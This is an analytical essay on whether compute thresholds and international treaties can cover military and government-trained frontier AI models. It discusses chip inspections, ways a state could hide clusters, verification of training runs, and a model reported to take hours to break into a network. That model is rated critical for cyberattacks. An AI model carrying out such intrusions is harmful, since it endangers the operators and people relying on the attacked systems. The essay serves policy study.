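In the EU, a company's duties continue when an army uses its commercial model. A ministry that trained a model for itself would be harder to regulate, because the duties fall on whoever places a model on the EU market. The European Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, including uses that affect people's rights in the EU. A lawyer could argue that this covers a ministry's own model, but the ministry could invoke the state's powers over national security.

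Computing power is a neutral measure of a model, but legislators applied it mainly to private developers. That choice, rather than the measure itself, creates the gap for government models, and it leaves out civilian government laboratories as well as military ones.

### Whether computation still predicts ability

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is a good test because Gupta and Reddie count it among the state-of-the-art Chinese models. According to DeepSeek's technical reports, R1's base model, V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

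DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 mainly through reinforcement learning. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper, the company reported that this work took about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with roughly 2.8 million for V3. About 5 per cent more chip time therefore greatly improved the model's mathematics and programming. The states are right to count reinforcement learning, but even with it included, R1 would still have fallen far below their threshold.

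Distillation, or training a small model on a large one's output, weakens the link further. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, to train smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and programming tests.

New York's 2025 bill, as published by the New York State Senate, counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. The version the governor first signed covered distilled models whose computation cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The 2026 amendments contain no separate rule for distilled models.

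The EU's guidelines count the original model's computation when deciding whether a distilled version is general-purpose (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). This rule is sensible when one company makes both models, but it is much harder to apply when a developer has trained on the answers of a rival's model, because the developer may not know how much computation the rival used.

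A training total also leaves out the computation a model uses while it works. GPT-6 Astra usually needed many hours to break into the Zero Energy network, so a user who stopped it after one hour would probably have seen it fail, even though its training total was the same. Someone with a large budget can also run many copies at once, which changes the danger but not the model's legal status.

Biological models are the clearest case of possible danger at small scale. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The three state laws have no lower threshold for biological models. They also cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general output, so they could miss a specialised biological model of any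 size.

Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens of genetic code, which works out to 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is well below every current threshold for frontier models but above the old threshold for biological models. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, so the model's size alone doesn't show that it is dangerous.

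The largest training runs have kept growing. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) found no known model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. By April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the EU's lower threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). France and Germany had already pressed for a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but in April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

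Whether the computing threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. The AI Act's strictest model duties are meant for models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As the frontier advances, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that no longer fit that description, which is a reason to raise it. But if the aim is to catch dangerous models, there is a reason to lower it. A model that can help make a pathogen doesn't become safer because a better one exists, and more efficient training lets developers reach the same ability with less computation.

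Training computation still partly predicts how capable a model will be. The largest developers can use efficient methods too, and with equally good methods, more computation should usually produce a better general-purpose model. A high threshold is therefore likely to catch a new dangerous ability when it first appears, at a company spending heavily on training. It is much less likely to catch models that reach the same ability months later with less computation.

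### Regulating the developer

Some dangers depend more on how a company works than on any one model. A company may guard its files poorly, give unreleased models too much freedom or punish staff who report problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should regulate the largest developers as organisations, and they suggest spending on AI research and development as one possible test of which developers to cover. A company couldn't avoid such a rule by splitting up a training run or distilling a model.

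The state laws already do some of this. They identify developers by computing power, then require the large ones to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. California also protects employees who report such risks. These duties are better placed on organisations than on products, because customers never see most of the behaviour the duties cover.

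The drawback is that these thresholds leave out small developers. California's legislature acknowledges in the text of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and could require another law. It still raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million while considering the bill, to meet opponents' objections.

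Revenue is a particularly poor test for a state laboratory, which may be funded entirely by the government and could train a model as large as any company's without earning any revenue. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has no product yet would also have no revenue. Even a company that grows very quickly would meet the test only after a delay, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

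Spending would be a better measure of all of them. New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computation for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the 2026 amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test. The change made things easier for companies working in both states, but the spending test could more easily have covered a government laboratory.

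A spending test would still need a definition of "developer" that included government bodies. Otherwise, the result could depend on whether a government does the work itself or hires a contractor. Private companies run some American nuclear weapons laboratories, including Lawrence Livermore in California, under federal contracts. On the wording alone, such a company might count as a large frontier developer if it trained a big enough model, while an army laboratory doing the same work might not.

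### Computation as a first filter

In 2024, Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that she had raised some relevant problems but misrepresented how regulations use the thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concedes that compute is only a "very imperfect proxy for risk". It argues that compute thresholds should pick out models that deserve a closer look, and tests of dangerous capability should then trigger extra safeguards.

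This is a good defence against the complaint that the thresholds catch harmless models. The developer of a harmless model has to run some tests and write some reports, and in the EU it can ask the Commission to lift the stricter duties. Testing every model would take far more work, and a regulator needs some easy way to decide where to start.

Describing the threshold as a filter is a weaker defence against the complaint that it misses dangerous models, because a developer below the line may have no duty to look for the danger. The EU can correct some of these mistakes by designating a model itself, including after an alert from its scientific panel. California only encourages developers to report serious incidents with general-purpose models below 10²⁶ FLOP. If outside researchers found that the 400-billion-parameter model in the worked example could help make a pathogen, the state's safety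 duties still wouldn't apply to it. The filter would be much safer if evidence of danger could bring a model of any size under the rules.

### The four cases

| Case | Would a compute threshold cover it? | Do the current laws cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A. A bank uses a company's frontier model | Yes | Yes, through duties on the company |
| B. A defence ministry uses the same model | Yes | Yes for the company's model, but not for the ministry's own changes |
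| C. An army builds a small model that only recognises military targets | No | No |
| D. A government secretly trains its own frontier model | Yes, if the rule binds governments | Not clearly in the EU or California; no in New York and probably not in Illinois |

The company has the same duties whether the bank or the ministry uses its model, but the ministry might also modify its copy. Under the EU's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the changes take more than a third of the computation that trained the original, which would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the 400-billion-parameter model. Removing safeguards takes far less, so even if the rule applied to ministries, it would not cover one of the changes that matter most.

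The targeting model is far too small to reach any of the thresholds. Gupta and Reddie describe Ukrainian military models with millions of parameters. By the rule of thumb, a model with 10 million parameters would need more than 160 quadrillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A larger targeting model could also fall outside the EU's rules, because the European Commission's guidelines don't count a model as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and they give chess and weather models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as examples. Lowering the threshold enough to include the targeting model would also cover a vast number of ordinary models.

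Computing power has its clearest advantage over capability tests when a government trains a model in secret, because outsiders who can't test the model may still notice the data centre that trained it. For this reason, proposals for treaty inspections often concentrate on data centres. The advantage shrinks if the government starts from an open-weight model. A law could add the original developer's computation to the total, but outside observers would see signs only of the much smaller amount that the government used itself.

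## Whether an international agreement could cover military AI

Detecting a secret government data centre achieves little if the government never agreed to any limits. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) call arms control the exception among states. Governments are reluctant to give up anything with high military value or to let inspections expose their weaknesses. A rule based on danger won't restrain armed forces that reject every limit, even if the rule fits the risk well.

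Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible. But an agreement could cover military AI without banning it, for example by requiring anyone who trains a very large model to declare it. They also argue that limits work better when they are simple and few states have to agree. Both conditions hold fairly well here, since training computation is a single number and few countries can train a frontier model.

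An agreement could exempt armed forces, apply the same limits and inspections to them as to everyone else, or apply the same limits with less intrusive inspections.

### Rules for civilian AI only

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization modelled on the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and action against money laundering. It would certify countries that had put the agreed safety standards into law and could enforce them, while national regulators dealt with the companies. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

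A government might sign to keep its access to foreign markets. Its own regulators would do the inspecting, so it could also keep foreign inspectors out of its leading laboratories. The organisation could certify only countries whose laws include the trade restrictions. A government would then have to change its own law to avoid punishing an offender. If a few large markets left, however, others might follow.

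Trager and colleagues also consider military AI an urgent problem, but they would start with civilian AI because companies were building most advanced systems and arms control is slow. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, and the US government invested about $3 billion. They also expect civilian rules to influence armed forces indirectly, because military technology relies on civilian products and regulators could test monitoring methods on companies first.

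Their report defines civilian AI in two ways. The first depends on how people use the technology, which would put a defence ministry's use of a commercial model outside the rules. The second counts all AI as civilian unless it is built under the state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. The second definition suits frontier risk much better, because a company's model stays covered whoever buys it.

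Neither definition covers case D, in which a government secretly trains its own frontier model for its armed forces. Without cheating, the government could hold a valid certificate for its civilian regulation and use the easier access to chips that came with it, while its military laboratory worked under no international rules.

### The same limits and inspections for everyone

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require on-site American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. These limits would apply to governments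 as well as companies, with no exemption for armed forces, so the model in case D would be illegal.

Inspectors would mainly check chips. Within 120 days, each state would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty's technical body would track new chips from the factory and monitor how their owners used them. If evidence pointed to an undeclared site, other members could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in.

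The government in case D would therefore have to hide its chips. Scher and colleagues estimate how hard clusters of different sizes would be to find, and calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scaling up that calculation gives a rough idea of what a hidden cluster could do:

| Hidden H100 chips | Difficulty of finding them | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to train the earlier example model (3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP) |
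|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to find | 3 hours | 4 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 6 weeks |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 14 months |
| 100 | Close to the size where finding them gets quite difficult | 4 months | More than 11 years |

These times don't include any extra efficiency lost when the chips work together, so real runs would take longer. Even so, a government might hide enough chips that it could break the treaty's limit within weeks, though it would need more than a year to train a model as large as the earlier example. More efficient training methods would shorten these times, which is why the draft also restricts research into them.

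The draft has a serious gap, because the two leading powers, the United States and China, could each block a challenge inspection of their own sites. Such an inspection needs consensus on an executive council whose first members are those two countries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely partly on each country's intelligence services to watch the other.

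A government might sign an agreement because it feared losing control of superintelligence, or because members could keep using AI chips while outsiders lost access. But Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist. Armed forces would lose secrecy and have to give up new frontier models.

The treaty has probably become harder to write since November 2025. Scher and colleagues designed it mainly to control training, and warned that once a model could cause catastrophic harm, governments would have to control its use too. OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattacks, which suggests that such a model now exists. Inspectors would then need to know how armed forces were using their existing models, which is much more sensitive information than how many chips they own.

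### The same limits with lighter inspection of military sites

A clause in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow inspections to vary with a site's importance to national security, so sensitive sites would have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. Scher and colleagues expect this to make the treaty easier for armed forces and intelligence agencies to accept, but worry that other members might consider it unfair.

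Lighter inspection would be easier to accept if the treaty also required less. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare very large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them. Both could continue developing AI, and the warning would spare each from preparing for a surprise that might never come.

In case D, the government could carry on with its model and keep the model's purpose secret, but it would have to reveal that the training run existed. It could still hide the model's abilities and any run below the threshold. Such an agreement would therefore reduce the fear of surprise more than the risk of an accident. To make the model safer, the agreement would also need to require tests for dangerous abilities and misalignment. If the government's own staff ran these tests, other countries would largely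 have to trust the results.

Daley thinks both powers might want such warnings if neither expected a small lead to last. If one believed a large lead would give it a permanent advantage, it would have little reason to warn its rival.

### How nuclear safeguards treat military activity

Advocates of AI inspections often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors don't cover all military activity. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The treaty doesn't require the five nuclear-armed states it recognises to accept safeguards, although they have volunteered some civilian sites. The five include the United States and China, whose participation matters most for AI.

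The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bans non-nuclear-weapon states from making nuclear explosives, but not from using nuclear material for other military purposes, such as powering a submarine. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, published in 1972, lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for such a purpose. The state must tell the agency about the activity and promise not to make explosives with the material. The state and the agency then agree on when safeguards will stop and resume, and the state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or to learn classified details about it.

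Nobody had used this provision by 2021, when Australia announced plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. Australia has since discussed an arrangement with the IAEA, as has Brazil, which is developing its own nuclear-powered submarine.

Exempting submarine fuel from routine inspection could greatly weaken assurance that it isn't being diverted to weapons. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount at which it can't rule out a bomb. Independent estimates put the fuel in one American or British submarine at hundreds of kilograms. Inspectors can't check that fuel in the usual way while it is at sea, possibly for decades. A state that wanted to make a bomb would still have to remove the fuel from the reactor and process it, which would take time and might attract attention.

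A similar provision for AI chips would give much less protection. If a defence ministry withdrew 10,000 chips for permitted military work, it could switch them to a banned training run by changing the software. By the calculation above, the run could exceed Scher and colleagues' limit in little more than a day. Nuclear inspectors can also look for missing material, but this check wouldn't work for chips because all 10,000 would still be there after the banned run. AI inspectors would need evidence of how the ministry had used the chips, even at military sites.

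### Checking a training run without revealing its content

Arms control agreements have often limited what inspectors can see. Under the 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving a former missile plant, but they couldn't enter the plant. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers. No member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so such inspections have had little testing in real disputes.

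The simplest checks at a data centre use physical evidence. Inspectors could count the chips, seal the equipment, and measure its electricity use and heat. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slower cables could let an army use its models while preventing large training runs. A state could also keep its AI chips apart from its other military computers to limit what inspectors see.

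Inspectors would need more detail to check a permitted training run. The operator could keep a sealed log of what the chips did, and inspectors could pick parts of it at random for a trusted computer to rerun. If 5 per cent of the parts were false and inspectors checked 60, they would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one false part. The computer could stay inside the military site and report only whether the results matched. However, both sides would have to trust the computer, and this method couldn't detect training on chips the state had never declared.

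Cryptography might remove the need to repeat the work. A zero-knowledge proof could, in principle, show that a training run followed an approved method without revealing the training data. But a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024 took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. The earlier example model has 40,000 times as many parameters, and training takes a very large number of steps.

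Even a narrow report can reveal secrets. Daley points out that a series of reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine these clues with satellite images and hiring records, or store them until better AI could analyse them. Researchers have recently measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley thinks no one has yet shown that a full inspection system could control them when the rival is a state.

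Current methods could therefore provide decent evidence about the amount of computing at a known site, especially with inspectors present. They are much weaker at checking what a run is doing without exposing its contents. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Speed also matters, because discovering a banned run after the state has trained and copied the model gives little warning.

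### What the sceptics argue

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons for three reasons. AI has many more everyday uses. No AI input is as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium, since smugglers have moved advanced chips and anyone can copy software. Finally, even one old nuclear bomb changes a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The commentary favours standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which Trager and colleagues also use as one of their models.

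These are good reasons to doubt that governments could stop AI from spreading, but weaker reasons to reject inspections of the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips in places that others can often find. The argument about gradual value also strengthens the case for warnings, because a government loses less by revealing that it has started a training run if a small lead isn't decisive.

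Other sceptics expect an agreement to fail if it covers military AI at all. Existing law gives them some support. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exclusions for defence recur across the AI rules of the 20 countries and other jurisdictions it studied. Dasdan also cites Russia and Ukraine, which went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on weapons. But countries at war have much stronger reasons to refuse limits than rivals at peace do.

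The nuclear test ban talks of 1963 are a closer comparison. Daley recounts that the Soviet Union had offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. They left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive inspection, and signed a treaty on the rest. This suggests that dropping the most sensitive part can save an agreement. Daley also expects a vicious circle in AI talks, in which fear of spying reduces access, the remaining uncertainty leads domestic opponents to demand more proof, and those demands increase the fear of spying.

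The test ban also supports the opposite worry, that a civilian-only pact would push dangerous work into state laboratories. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before. A government could respond similarly to strict civilian rules by hiring a company's researchers as defence contractors and putting their project under a ministry.

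Most companies would probably stay on the civilian side, because they want to sell their models to the public. The projects most likely to move to the military side would be those that are valuable to the state without public sales, and these could include some of the most dangerous. Nobody has tried a civilian-only pact for frontier AI, so we don't know how large this shift would be. Scher and colleagues thought that large secret state facilities probably didn't exist in 2025, but that governments might build them as they came to see AI as strategically important. Dangerous projects could therefore plausibly move to the military side even without a pact.

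### The Paris Call and Guterres's proposals

Neither of the main international initiatives of November 2026 clearly covers military systems. The Paris Call, signed on 9 November, commits governments and companies to develop a common way to evaluate frontier models. It covers cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) gave an earlier list of six states and ten companies, and noted that others could still join. The United States and China are on neither list.

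The declaration doesn't mention military AI. Developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That covers a model a company is training for a defence ministry, but probably not a copy that the ministry runs on its own classified network. Signatories also promise to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so a country that exempts its armed forces can keep doing so. The declaration includes no inspections. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that it lacks means of enforcement. The government in case D could sign the declaration without changing much.

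UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council on 24 November that the framework should have credible, independent oversight. He also wanted common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks.

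In the same speech, Guterres made separate proposals for military AI. He repeated his call for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons and said only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He warned that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring, but Xinhua doesn't report him saying whether the risk framework would cover armed forces.

That is less likely because he urged countries to build cooperation through the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, both of which the General Assembly has limited to non-military AI. To include case D, either the Assembly would have to widen those mandates or governments would have to negotiate the framework elsewhere.
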